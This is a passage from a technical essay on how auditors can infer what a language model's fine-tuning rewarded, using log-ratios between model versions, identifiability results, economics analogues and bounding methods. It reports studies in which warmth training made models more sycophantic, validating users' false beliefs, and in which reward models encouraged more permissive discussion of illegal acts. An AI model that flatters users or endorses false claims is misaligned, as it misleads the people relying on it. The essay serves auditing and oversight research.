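Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. In the two-token example, the model makes a choice in three states, so there are six token rewards and three free numbers. These are the constant for the prompt and the potentials of A and B. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a two-token response would leave 50,001 free numbers.

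Setting v to zero everywhere makes each token's reward equal to β times its log-ratio. In the example, A then gets 0.26 and X gets 0.38, and this split of the credit fits as well as those in the table. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods for inferring rewards implicitly set v to zero, which amounts to assuming that the agent is myopic and ignores the future. An auditor who colours each token of a transcript by its log-ratio and reads the colours as rewards makes the same assumption.

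### Which data can answer which question

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general test. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward R and returns the data that R would produce with unlimited sampling. The invariance partition of f divides all possible rewards into observationally equivalent groups. A question is also a function, g, which takes a reward and returns an answer. The data suffice for the question if

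f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. One pair that breaks the rule is enough to show that no amount of data will help. The question "what did training pay for A?" has the answers 0, 0.5 and 1 in the three columns, so the two versions cannot answer it. The question "how much more did AX earn than AY?" has the answer 1 in all of them.

Skalse and colleagues then worked out the partition for many kinds of data. Besides potential shaping, they needed an operation for tasks with random outcomes. Suppose an agent calls a tool that succeeds half the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Swapping the two rewards leaves the average unchanged, so the agent has the same reason to call the tool. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution because it moves reward among the possible next states while preserving the average.

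| Data, in unlimited quantity | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Choice probabilities of an agent with an entropy bonus | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Which actions are optimal in each state | Both of these, and how much worse the other actions are |
| Total score of every complete episode | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for steps that no episode reaches |
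| Noisy comparisons between complete episodes | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps that no episode reaches |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of episodes | Rewards for impossible steps |

Boltzmann-rational agents choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, but they compute that value as if they would act perfectly afterwards. They have the same partition as agents with an entropy bonus, so the result for choice probabilities holds under either account of imperfect choice.

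Knowing only the optimal actions reveals much less, because they don't show how much worse the other actions are. An auditor has only this information when training has no KL penalty and reaches its optimum.

Disclosed scores help less here than they did for single responses. Even if a developer disclosed the total score of every episode, those totals would not determine how much credit each step receives. Comparisons between fragments of episodes would determine this if the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the rate at which judges choose the lower-reward fragment then reveals how much the two rewards differ. Perfectly accurate comparisons reveal only the order of the fragments, so noisy judges are more informative in this respect.

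### The same problem in economics

Economists reached these conclusions earlier, using what they call dynamic discrete choice models to study people who repeatedly choose among a few options, such as when to replace a bus engine or retire. They attribute the apparent randomness in these choices to shocks to each option's appeal that the chooser sees and the researcher does not. In inverse reinforcement learning, the randomness comes from an entropy bonus. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models imply the same behaviour if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like distribution.

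John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not determine preferences in dynamic discrete choice models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that a researcher must fix the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor, and the present and future value of one reference option before the data determine the value of every other option. If the discount factor is not fixed, the data do not even determine whether people care about the future, because a model in which they ignore it can fit equally well.

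With the shocks and the discount factor fixed, researchers can make some comparisons without assuming anything about the reference option. For example, they can compare choosing option i today and the reference option tomorrow with choosing the reference option on both days, given optimal choices afterwards. As in the two-token example, the data determine how the sequences compare but not the reward for a single step.

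An auditor has one advantage over an economist, who must guess the distribution of human shocks. The exponential form of the later model follows from an objective that the developer can disclose, and the discount factor is a setting in the training code. If the developer withholds the discount factor, the auditor faces the economists' problem and must either impose restrictions on the reward, as *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) does, or assume a range for the discount factor.

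The usual normalisation sets the reward of a chosen action, the anchor, to zero in every state. Kang sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. Differences in log-probability between each action and the anchor give the differences in their long-run value.
2. Because the anchor's own reward is zero, its long-run value comes entirely from later states. This gives an equation for v with a single solution.
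3. Subtracting the value of later states from each action's long-run value leaves its reward.

For fine-tuned models, the calculation uses log-ratios instead of log-probabilities. In the two-token example, with B as the anchor for the first token, it returns the column "paid at the end" if Y is the anchor for the second token and "paid at the start" if X is. The choice of anchor therefore determines whether the same two models appear to show that training rewarded X or A. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* allows a wider family of conventions that fix the average reward in each state. For example, requiring rewards to average zero gives A a reward of 0.25 and X a reward of 0.5.

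An anchor adds information only when the value assigned to it is correct. If the reward code shows that declining to continue receives a reward of exactly zero at every step, using that action as the anchor recovers the true rewards in every state where the model can decline.

Some machine-learning methods try to learn the division between reward and potential from the data. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017), a network learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitator's, using a score with separate terms for reward and potential. Kang shows that the exact solution recovers only the log-probabilities of the expert's actions. Extracting a reward from them requires further conditions, including that the reward does not depend on the action and that the environment has no randomness. An auditor should therefore check those conditions before treating a reward from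 such software as a finding about individual steps.

### Questions that still have an answer

Engineers and economists often use inferred rewards for different purposes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model with 360 million parameters that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It only had to produce good routes. Economists studying car ownership in Denmark, however, wanted to predict behaviour under tax rates the country had never tried. An auditor who asks what behaviour a developer's reward would produce in a new setting is asking the same kind of question as these economists.

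Some of these questions have definite answers even though the reward is not uniquely determined. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) develops a framework for identifying which ones do, covering changes to payoffs and to the set of available choices. It follows the same logic as the sufficiency test, with the predicted behaviour as g.

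*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* applies this approach to inverse reinforcement learning. Potential shaping changes every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, so the difference between two policies stays the same. An auditor who knows β can therefore use β times the log-ratio in place of the unknown reward when comparing policies. For example, the auditor could calculate how much better or worse an agent that always writes tests first would have scored than the released one under the training reward, but not how much of the score came from writing tests. The comparison requires the same environment and discount factor as in training.

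The auditor can also predict what would happen if the developer removed an option and retrained on the same reward. If X were no longer available after A, every remaining response in the table would total 0 in all three columns, so training would no longer favour A under any of them.

Changing how the environment responds, however, can distinguish the three rewards that were indistinguishable in the original task. Suppose the developer retrains from the same earlier model with a limit of one token, so that the response ends after A or B, and keeps the reward for the first token the same. If the original reward came at the end, A now gets no reward and its probability stays at 50 percent. If it was split evenly, A gets 0.5 and its probability rises to 62 percent. If it came at the start, A's probability rises to 73 percent.

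The auditor can still report a range. If B earned nothing and A earned between 0 and 1, the identified set for A's probability is the interval from 50 to 73 percent. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) finds that data determine only a narrow set of counterfactuals exactly, and studies how to bound the rest. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by the same economists, derives sharp bounds and shows that the identified set for any single-number outcome is an interval.

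### When the environment changes

Without limits on the reward, the interval can cover every number. Return to the agent whose tool succeeds half the time, and suppose that it could instead answer directly for a known reward of 0. The two versions show that calling the tool was worth 0.5 on average. A reward of x for success and 1 − x for failure fits this for any x. If the tool improves and succeeds 90 percent of the time, the average becomes

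0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x,

which can be anything. With x = 1, calling the tool is now worth 0.9. With x = −9, it is worth −7.1, and an agent retrained on that reward would almost never call it.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general version as their Theorem 4.2, which holds for any true reward, any training environment and any new environment. For each state and action whose next-state probabilities differ between the two environments, even slightly, we can choose any expected reward. Some reward function that is equivalent to the true one in training will have exactly those expected rewards in the new environment. The result applies to every data source that can be computed from the long-run values of actions, including the agent's full policy.

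This result applies to unrestricted rewards, and modest assumptions weaken it a great deal. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, then x must lie between 0 and 1. Calling the improved tool is then worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so its value must be positive, though we can't tell exactly how large it is.

The theorem also assumes that the reward can depend on the next state. If it depends only on the current state and action, it can't be redistributed across next states, and potential shaping is the only remaining ambiguity. That restriction would be hard to defend for a coding agent whose reward depends on whether its tests passed.

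Even where the restriction holds, it may give an auditor little protection. Suppose the agent acts again after seeing the tool's result, and each transcript is a separate state. Subtracting 10 from the reward for every action after a success and adding 10 after a failure is ordinary potential shaping. These changes average out when the tool succeeds half the time, so the agent behaves as before, but they don't average out when the tool succeeds 90 percent of the time.

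The same sensitivity makes a second environment useful as evidence. Suppose the developer actually trained another model with the one-token limit, and it gives A a probability of 62 percent. Then the reward for A was 0.5 higher than the reward for B, which rules out two of the three columns and reduces the free numbers from three to two. Training could still have added some amount to the reward for every first token and subtracted the same amount from the reward for every second one.

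Cao and colleagues show when the policies from two environments determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. A change to the reward leaves both policies the same only if it is potential shaping in both environments, though the potentials may differ between them. If adding a constant is the only such change, the two policies determine the reward up to that constant. Environments with different discount factors can also meet the condition. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the case where only the discount factor differs, and also the case of three environments.

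Two training runs with different KL penalties do not help in this way, because they use the same environment and all three columns fit both runs.

A deadline can sometimes take the place of a second environment, because an agent's choices change as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that these changes can determine a reward that stays the same over time, but only if the agent could reach every state in the same number of steps. Language models don't meet this condition. Their transcripts only grow, so a state that occurs after three tokens can never occur after five. The method could work for language models only if the auditor assumed that the reward depends on something that recurs, such as the type of tool called.

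A second environment that is enough in theory may still reveal very little in practice. In the tool example, training at a success rate of 90 percent gives a second average, and the two averages determine the rewards for success and failure. The auditor finds the gap between the rewards by dividing the difference in averages by 0.4, the difference in success rates. If the second success rate were 51 percent, the auditor would divide by 0.01 instead, and any error in the difference between the averages would have 40 times the effect.

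Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study this problem for competing firms, where changes in a rival's behaviour provide some of the variation. In the simplest case, cutting the variation tenfold means about a hundred times as much data is needed. In the 2,204 quarterly observations of airline routes they examined, even the best-measured effect of a rival's presence had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while the observed behaviour spanned only 8.9.

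For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) offers a way to detect the problem. It relates what the data can determine to the curvature of the criterion used to fit the weights. If changing a combination of weights barely alters the fit, the data do little to determine that combination. An auditor could check this before asking a developer for more training runs, then request the changes in tools or length limits that would separate the rewards that the existing data can't distinguish.

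## Splitting a reward into named objectives

Comparing two versions of a model can give an auditor the relative rewards for every response to a prompt, but the result is a very long list of numbers. To turn it into a statement like "training rewarded flattery", the auditor describes responses by a few recognisable features, such as warmth or length, and works out how much each feature contributed to the reward.

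### Features and weights

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of K features,

r(x,y) = w₁f₁(x,y) + w₂f₂(x,y) + … + w_K f_K(x,y),

where f_k(x,y) measures how strongly response y shows feature k, and the weight w_k is the reward for one unit of that feature. If training was optimal, any two responses y and y′ to the same prompt satisfy

β × (difference in log-ratios) = w₁[f₁(x,y) − f₁(x,y′)] + … + w_K[f_K(x,y) − f_K(x,y′)].

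Comparing responses to the same prompt cancels the constant for that prompt, along with any feature that is the same in every response. If all the responses to a medical question give medical advice, comparing them reveals nothing about the weight on giving medical advice.

Each pair of responses gives one linear equation. The equations determine a feature's weight only if that feature varies separately from the others among responses to the same prompt. If one release changed several reward signals, the weights describe the combined effect of those changes.

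*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent, and so writes the log-ratio in a similar form, with one term for each concept. The paper warns that some terms may be properties that nobody meant to reward but that correlate with preferred responses. A weighted sum also leaves out interactions, such as a reward for warmth only when the answer is correct. The auditor can add "warm and correct" as a separate feature, but then has another unknown weight to estimate.

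### Two features that always appear together

Suppose that every response in an audit is either warm and in agreement with the user, or neither. With β equal to 1, the warm, agreeing responses have log-ratios 1.2 higher than the others. The only equation is

w_warmth + w_agreement = 1.2.

Any two weights that sum to 1.2 fit perfectly, including 1.2 and 0, 0 and 1.2, or 3 and −1.8. More responses of the same two kinds would only give the same equation again, so they wouldn't narrow down the weights.

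If neither weight is negative, each lies between 0 and 1.2. The two weights must sum to 1.2, so a weight of 1 on warmth leaves exactly 0.2 for agreement. An auditor who reported only the two ranges would allow impossible combinations, such as both weights being zero.

Sign restrictions like this one can shrink the identified set considerably, as they do in the numerical examples of *Partially Linear Models under Data Combination* (2022). But a developer worried about sycophancy might reward warmth and penalise agreement, with weights of 1.5 and −0.3. The restriction would then exclude the true weights, and this error would not show up in the data.

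Many fitting methods hide the problem by returning a single answer. A method that penalizes large squared weights would give each feature 0.6, while one that adds features one at a time would give the whole 1.2 to the first one it added.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable and Reliable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease*, Bondade (2026) inferred rewards from the typing rhythms of 85 people, 42 of whom had the disease. Two of the four features, effort and smoothness, had a correlation of 1.000 in typical contexts, so Bondade could not determine from the data how much weight each should have, and replaced both with one feature, consistency. An auditor who cannot separate warmth from agreement could likewise report that training rewarded "warm agreement" with a weight of 1.2, without dividing that weight between the two.

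Features can also be inseparable in a less obvious way when a task has several steps. Suppose an agent always closes the files it opens. With no discounting, adding 1 to the reward for opening a file and subtracting 1 from the reward for closing it is potential shaping, so the agent's behaviour determines only the sum of the two weights. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a general condition that rules out such cases. Without safety constraints, the condition is that no combination of the features is potential shaping, except the one where every reward is zero.

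### Responses that separate the features

A warm response that disagrees with the user would separate the weight on warmth from the weight on agreement. If its log-ratio is 0.9 above that of a response that is neither warm nor agreeing, the weight on warmth is 0.9, and the remaining 0.3 of the combined 1.2 is the weight on agreement. An auditor with access to token probabilities can write such a response and compute its probability under both models, so neither model has to generate it.

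Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built a dataset that could serve as a template. A user states a claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and asks the model for the answer. Across the examples, the truth of the claim and the presence of praise in the response vary independently. Vennemeyer and colleagues could increase agreement with false claims while barely affecting praise, and the reverse, by adding different directions to the models' activations. This is a reason to give praise and agreement separate weights instead of one for "sycophancy", though it doesn't show what any training run rewarded. The dataset also needs the false claims, because agreement and accuracy would always appear together if users only made true ones.

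Another way to separate features is to rewrite existing responses. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) prompted GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text and nothing else, then compared a reward model's scores for the two versions. GPT-4o also tended to correct typos, which biased the comparison. *RATE* therefore used GPT-4o again to restore the original attribute in the rewritten text, and compared the scores of the two rewrites, both of which had clean spelling.

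To test this, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should have had almost no effect on the reward. Comparing average scores made an initial vowel seem to lower the reward, as did comparing originals with single rewrites. The double rewrite gave an effect near zero. The double-rewrite method assumes that accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect. An auditor without the reward model could apply the same procedure to log-ratios.

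It takes a lot of data to tell apart the effects of highly correlated features, just as it does when environments barely differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, for two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the number of experimental samples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − ρ)².

Even a clean separation may not reveal what the developer rewarded. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to give warmer responses, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also 40 percent more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to a summary by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026). Yet the instructions for rewriting the training responses, given in a preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic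 makes them less reliable* (2025), required preserving all factual details.

An auditor who assumed optimal training could therefore find a positive weight on agreement that nobody put into the objective. The instructions did call for validating users' feelings, which is close to agreement, so the training examples may not have been entirely neutral. Either way, the weight would describe a real change in the models.

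### The lowest and highest possible weights

With more features, the auditor can find the range of each weight by linear programming, a standard method for minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. The weights are the unknowns, each contrast gives an equation, and each sign restriction gives an inequality. For each weight, the auditor solves for the smallest value that these constraints allow, then for the largest.

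Suppose the features are warmth, agreement and length, and that β is again 1. Compared with a short, neutral response, a warm and agreeing one has a log-ratio 1.2 higher, and a long and agreeing one has a log-ratio 0.5 higher. The equations are

w_warmth + w_agreement = 1.2
w_agreement + w_length = 0.5.

If no weight is negative, the second equation limits agreement's weight to 0.5, so warmth must account for at least 0.7 of the first gap. The auditor can therefore state that training rewarded warmth. Agreement's weight could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the evidence doesn't establish that training rewarded it.

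| Assumptions | Warmth | Agreement | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two equations only | Any value | Any value | Any value |
| No weight is negative | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| No weight is negative, and unlisted features change each gap by at most 0.1 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Length has no weight | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

These ranges are sharp because the weights that satisfy linear constraints form a convex set, so every value between the minimum and the maximum is produced by some weights in that set. Economists and statisticians use the same approach to bound causal effects. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (2025) covers problems with more unknowns than observed equations, and *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) identifies a class of causal problems for which the linear program's minimum and maximum are the sharp bounds.

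The program can also have no solution, which means the assumptions contradict the data. Suppose a third response, warm and long but not agreeing, has a log-ratio only 0.4 above the neutral response's. The three equations then give weights of 0.55 for warmth, 0.65 for agreement and −0.15 for length, so no set of non-negative weights fits. Training may have penalised length or not reached the optimum, or the list of features may be incomplete.

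### Features missing from the list

Leaving a feature off the list is the same as assuming that its weight is zero. In the last row of the table, an auditor who never thought of length narrows the bounds on warmth and agreement to exact values, but those values can be wrong. If the true weights are 1.2 for warmth, 0 for agreement and 0.5 for length, this auditor reports a reward for agreement that did not exist.

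*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a smaller set of features makes a reward easier to identify and interpret. The easier identification, however, comes from the added assumption that no other feature matters.

Sometimes no combination of the listed features fits the contrasts, which shows that a feature is missing. But if the missing feature always accompanies a listed one, the fit stays perfect and the missing feature's weight is counted as part of the listed feature's weight. Suppose the warm, agreeing responses also use more emoji. The equation for the first gap then has three weights, so the two listed weights no longer have to sum to 1.2.

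The auditor can allow for this by assuming a limit on what unlisted features contribute to each gap, as in the third row of the table. A limit of 0.1 lowers the minimum weight on warmth from 0.7 to 0.5. The minimum stays above zero for any limit below 0.35, so unlisted features would have to contribute at least that much to a gap to overturn the finding.

### Finding the objectives automatically

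The linear program needs a list of features, and people may not think of the ones that matter. Obj-Disco, which Chen and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses language models to build the list. Its inputs are checkpoints from the training run and the reward scores of their responses. The user chooses how many objectives to look for, and the method adds them one at a time:

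1. Calculate the residual reward, the part of the scores that the objectives found so far do not explain.
2. Draw 100 prompts and keep the 25 with the largest average squared residuals across the checkpoints.
3. Show a language model how the responses to these prompts changed during training, three prompts at a time, and ask it for two candidate objectives per batch, each a short phrase such as "increase response length".
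4. Have a language model judge score responses on each candidate, fit the weights by linear regression on the earlier checkpoints, and pick the candidate that leaves the smallest error on the last one.
5. Add this candidate to the list if it passes two tests.

The procedure is greedy, so it makes the best single addition at each step and doesn't reconsider earlier choices. The regression allows only positive weights, but Chen and colleagues argue that this loses no generality, since an objective like "increase length" can be reworded as "reduce length" instead of being given a negative weight.

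The first test checks whether people could understand the objective. Chen and colleagues use two language models as stand-ins for human readers, and the models' average score must be within 0.15 of the objective's own score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second test checks whether the average score follows a simple curve during training, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off. This test is fairly lenient, because the permitted squared error of 0.12 allows typical misses of about a third of the scale.

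Chen and colleagues first tested the method on rewards they had built themselves. The reward for summaries of Reddit posts was an equal mix of thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language. They then tested the method on open-source reward models, whose objectives nobody had written down. The experiments used two language models, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

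Each list of objectives was judged by training a new model on it, then dividing that model's average score on the original reward by the score of the model trained on the original reward. Obj-Disco was the only method that consistently exceeded 90 percent, both with the known rewards and with the open-source reward models. Of the two simpler methods, one asked a language model for the whole list at once, and the other generated candidates and filtered them.

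Obj-Disco captures over 90 percent of reward behaviour in this sense, which does not mean that it recovers 90 percent of the weights. The ratio also includes whatever the model could do before training. If the starting model scored 0.6 and the fully trained one 0.8, a model scoring 0.72 would reach 90 percent of the trained model's score with only 60 percent of the improvement.

In a human study, 16 participants made 480 judgements about which of four responses most resembled one from the original trained model. They chose the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives most often, but only 35.6 percent of the time. They chose responses from the models based on the two simpler methods 27.1 and 16.7 percent of the time, and from the untrained model 20.6 percent. Random choice would give 25 percent for each.

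The safety case used a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. Obj-Disco listed at least one clearly harmful objective, such as discussing illegal acts more permissively, in 58.8 percent of 34 runs. The filtering method did so in 20.6 percent of runs, and the single request did so in none. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives did so in 44.1 percent, not significantly different from Obj-Disco's rate.

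Chen and colleagues then replaced one harmful objective with its opposite and retrained the model. They found no harmful objective in ten further runs. At the earlier detection rate, ten misses in a row would happen by chance about once in 7,000 attempts, so the change almost certainly had an effect.

### Why a good fit is not a unique answer

Obj-Disco fits its weights to the reward scores, so it doesn't need β or the assumption that training was optimal. But an outside auditor may lack both the scores and the intermediate checkpoints. When Chen and colleagues gave the method the scores but only the first and last versions of the model, one of four runs in the safety case found a harmful objective, compared with three of four using all the checkpoints.

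In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) train a small classifier to distinguish expert responses from a model's own, using a few features of each response, and treat the result as a reward. Auditors who have only text could start from this method. If training was optimal for a weighted sum of those features, a classifier fitted to the feature differences between the two versions' responses to the same prompt would estimate each weight divided by β.

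Features that appear together remain a problem even with the scores and the classifier. If warmth and agreement always coincide, a greedy search assigns the full 1.2 to one and leaves no residual for the other. A new model trained on the chosen feature might well learn both behaviours and earn the full original reward, so the 90 percent measure could not detect the mistake.

The published runs of the safety case show how much the lists can vary. One lists more permissiveness about illegal acts as an objective, with a weight of 0.08, while another lists less explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities, with a weight of 0.03. These would give a reader opposite impressions, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can discuss a crime without endorsing it. All four published runs that use the full set of checkpoints give the largest weight to more detailed,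 specific or informative responses.

Chen and colleagues attribute differences between runs to randomness in the language model that proposes objectives. More runs would average out this randomness, but they would not show how to divide a weight between features that always vary together.

Short, readable lists are still useful because people can check a phrase against example responses and act on it, as the retraining experiment showed. Lists also show differences that are lost in average scores. Obj-Disco found that one Skywork reward model encouraged outright refusal of harmful requests, while a smaller model from the same family encouraged hedging and disclaimers.

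Chen and colleagues suggest adding objectives until another one barely improves the fit. This rule could leave out a dangerous behaviour that arises on very few prompts, because including it might improve the fit very little.

An auditor could keep the readable phrases and report a range of weights for each. To find these ranges, the auditor would pool the candidate phrases from many runs and consider all the weight combinations that fit nearly as well as the best one. If the auditor measures fit by the average absolute error, linear programming can find the lowest and highest weight of each phrase among those combinations. A posterior distribution over the weights would add probabilities to the ranges, but the data alone could not determine those probabilities for features that never vary separately.

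Molinari recommends starting from the data alone and reporting how each added assumption changes the result. For an objective such as flattery, the auditor would report the range without sign restrictions, then with them, and then show how allowing for unlisted features changes it. No published study appears to have reported a fine-tuned model's objectives this way.

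## Bounds that do not assume perfect training

Most of the rewards and weights derived so far depend on training having reached the best possible penalised score. Real runs stop early, and a network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution however long it trains. An auditor can instead assume a limit on how far training fell short of that score. This gives a range of rewards, which widens as the limit grows.

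### An error allowance for each log-ratio

Suppose each log-ratio may miss the value that the tilt formula predicts by at most δ, in either direction. The errors for two responses to the same prompt may have opposite signs, so their reward gap satisfies

(log-ratio gap) − 2δ ≤ (reward gap)/β ≤ (log-ratio gap) + 2δ.

The auditor can tell which response earned the higher reward only if the log-ratio gap exceeds 2δ.

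In the three-response example, the log-ratio gap between C and A is 1.79. With a δ of 0.3, the reward gap lies between 1.19β and 2.39β. C must have had a higher reward than A for any δ below about 0.90, which is half of 1.79. This value is the conclusion's breakdown point, the largest violation of an assumption under which the conclusion still holds. A and B have the same log-ratio, so for any δ above zero, either could have had the higher reward.

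A δ of 0.90 allows each probability to be about 2.45 times too high or too low. If A and C had earned the same reward, perfect training could have given A, B and C probabilities of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.25. The later model gives them 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60. Doubting that training favoured C over A therefore means believing that it missed its target probabilities for A and C by a factor of about 2.4.

The 2δ rule can give too low a breakdown point because it ignores that probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, and training moves their probabilities from 0.50 each to 0.25 and 0.75. The log-ratio gap is 1.10, so the rule gives a breakdown point of 0.55. But equal rewards would have left both probabilities at 0.50, and 0.25 differs from that by 0.69 on the log scale, so the sharp breakdown point is 0.69. A language model has so many possible responses that the probabilities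 of the others can usually shift to keep the total at 1, and the simple rule is then exact.

Two versions alone can't force δ above zero unless the possible rewards are restricted, because some reward always fits them perfectly. For example, no pass-or-fail reward exactly fits the log-ratios of −0.51, −1.10 and 1.10 considered earlier. If A and B both failed the check, the formula predicts the same log-ratio for both, so δ must be at least 0.29. A repeated run also gives a minimum for δ. If a response's log-ratio differs by 0.4 between two runs with the same reward and settings, at least one run missed the optimal log-ratio by 0.2 or more.

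### Relaxing two assumptions at once

Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski introduced this kind of breakdown point in 1995, and Masten and Poirier (2019), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, extended it to several assumptions. Analysts usually choose their assumptions and report whatever follows. Masten and Poirier start from a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that support it:

1. Choose the unknown quantity.
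2. State a set of strong baseline assumptions.
3. Define a scale for weakening each one, from the baseline down to no assumption at all.
4. Work out the identified set at every point on those scales.
5. Find the combinations at which the whole identified set agrees with the conclusion.
6. Estimate the boundary of those combinations from the data.

The combinations of assumptions that support the conclusion form the robust region, and its boundary is the breakdown frontier. The frontier shows how much an analyst must strengthen one assumption to relax another and still support the conclusion.

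Masten and Poirier applied the method to data on the wages of former child soldiers in northern Uganda. Some of their conclusions relied on two assumptions: that becoming a child soldier was as good as random among people with similar backgrounds, and that each person would have had the same rank in the wage distribution either way. Sufficiently weak conclusions still held when both assumptions failed to some degree. Some stronger conclusions held when the assumption about ranks failed, but were more sensitive to failures of random assignment.

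The earlier example with warmth, agreement and length shows what a frontier could look like in an audit. With β equal to 1 and no negative weights, warmth's weight was at least 0.7. If imperfect training shifts each log-ratio by up to δ, and unlisted features change each gap by up to u, warmth's lowest possible weight becomes 0.7 − 2δ − 2u. The conclusion that training rewarded warmth therefore holds whenever δ + u is below 0.35. The frontier is the straight line δ + u = 0.35, so each extra 0.1 allowed for imperfect training leaves 0.1 less for missing features.

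An auditor needs to subtract only 2δ, because both gaps use the same neutral response and its error cancels. Treating the two gaps separately would mean subtracting 4δ.

The conclusion that training rewarded agreement has an empty robust region. Even under the strongest assumptions, with δ and u both at zero, agreement's weight could be zero, so weaker assumptions can't support the conclusion either.

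Masten and Poirier also describe how to weaken almost any assumption by supposing that it holds for part of a population and may fail in any way for the rest. An auditor could treat the prompts as the population. For example, the warmer of two responses might have the higher log-ratio by more than 2δ on 80 percent of prompts. If the limit δ may fail on up to 10 percent of prompts, training still rewarded the warmer response on at least 70 percent of them. If the limit may fail on 30 percent or more, it no longer follows that training rewarded the warmer response on most prompts.

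### Limits on the shortfall in score

A single δ for all responses is hard to defend when some are rare. Suppose perfect training would give a response a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the actual model gives it 1 in a million. The log-ratio is then off by 6.9, while the model's penalised score can be as little as 0.001β below the best possible. As derived earlier, this shortfall equals β times the KL divergence of the actual model from the perfectly trained one. Rare responses contribute little to that divergence, so correcting such an error would barely improve the score.

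Weak penalties cause a different problem because they can make δ too large to be useful. With a β of 0.001 and a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the formula predicts a log-ratio gap of 1,000 between a correct answer and a wrong one. If the actual gap is 10, δ must be at least 495, and with an allowance that large, we can't tell which of nearly any two responses has the higher reward. With no penalty, the formula doesn't apply.

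Limiting the shortfall in score avoids both problems. The auditor usually can't calculate the best possible score, but can compare the later model with particular alternatives. If training worked reasonably well, the later model should score no more than ε below any alternative that was available. Each alternative then gives an inequality that the unknown objective must satisfy.

Economists use such inequalities to infer costs and preferences from choices. They call them moment inequalities because "moment" is a statistical term for an average. *Moment Inequalities and Their Application* (Pakes, Porter and colleagues, 2015) sets out conditions under which they work and applies them to banks deciding how many cash machines to install. The data showed how many machines each bank chose but not what a machine cost to run. Suppose a bank stopped at ten machines, the tenth brought in $5,000 a month,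 and an eleventh would have brought in $4,000. If the choice was sensible, a machine costs between $4,000 and $5,000 a month to run.

The method requires that the banks' choices were best on average and that the analyst can work out what the alternatives would have earned. It doesn't require a model of what each bank knew or of how errors are distributed. Factors that the bank knew about and the analyst didn't are harder to deal with. Pakes and colleagues explain that these factors influence the choice itself, so they don't average out among the choices the analyst sees. For example, a bank with unusually low costs will install more machines, and the inequalities can mislead an analyst who treats its costs as typical.

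### Inferring values from bidders who are still learning

The closest precedent for an audit comes from online advertising, where the decision-maker is often an algorithm that is still learning. In a search-advertising auction, advertisers bid for positions beside the search results and pay when someone clicks. The search company sees the bids but not how much a click is worth to each advertiser. Earlier methods inferred that value by assuming every advertiser had already settled on the best bid given the others' bids.

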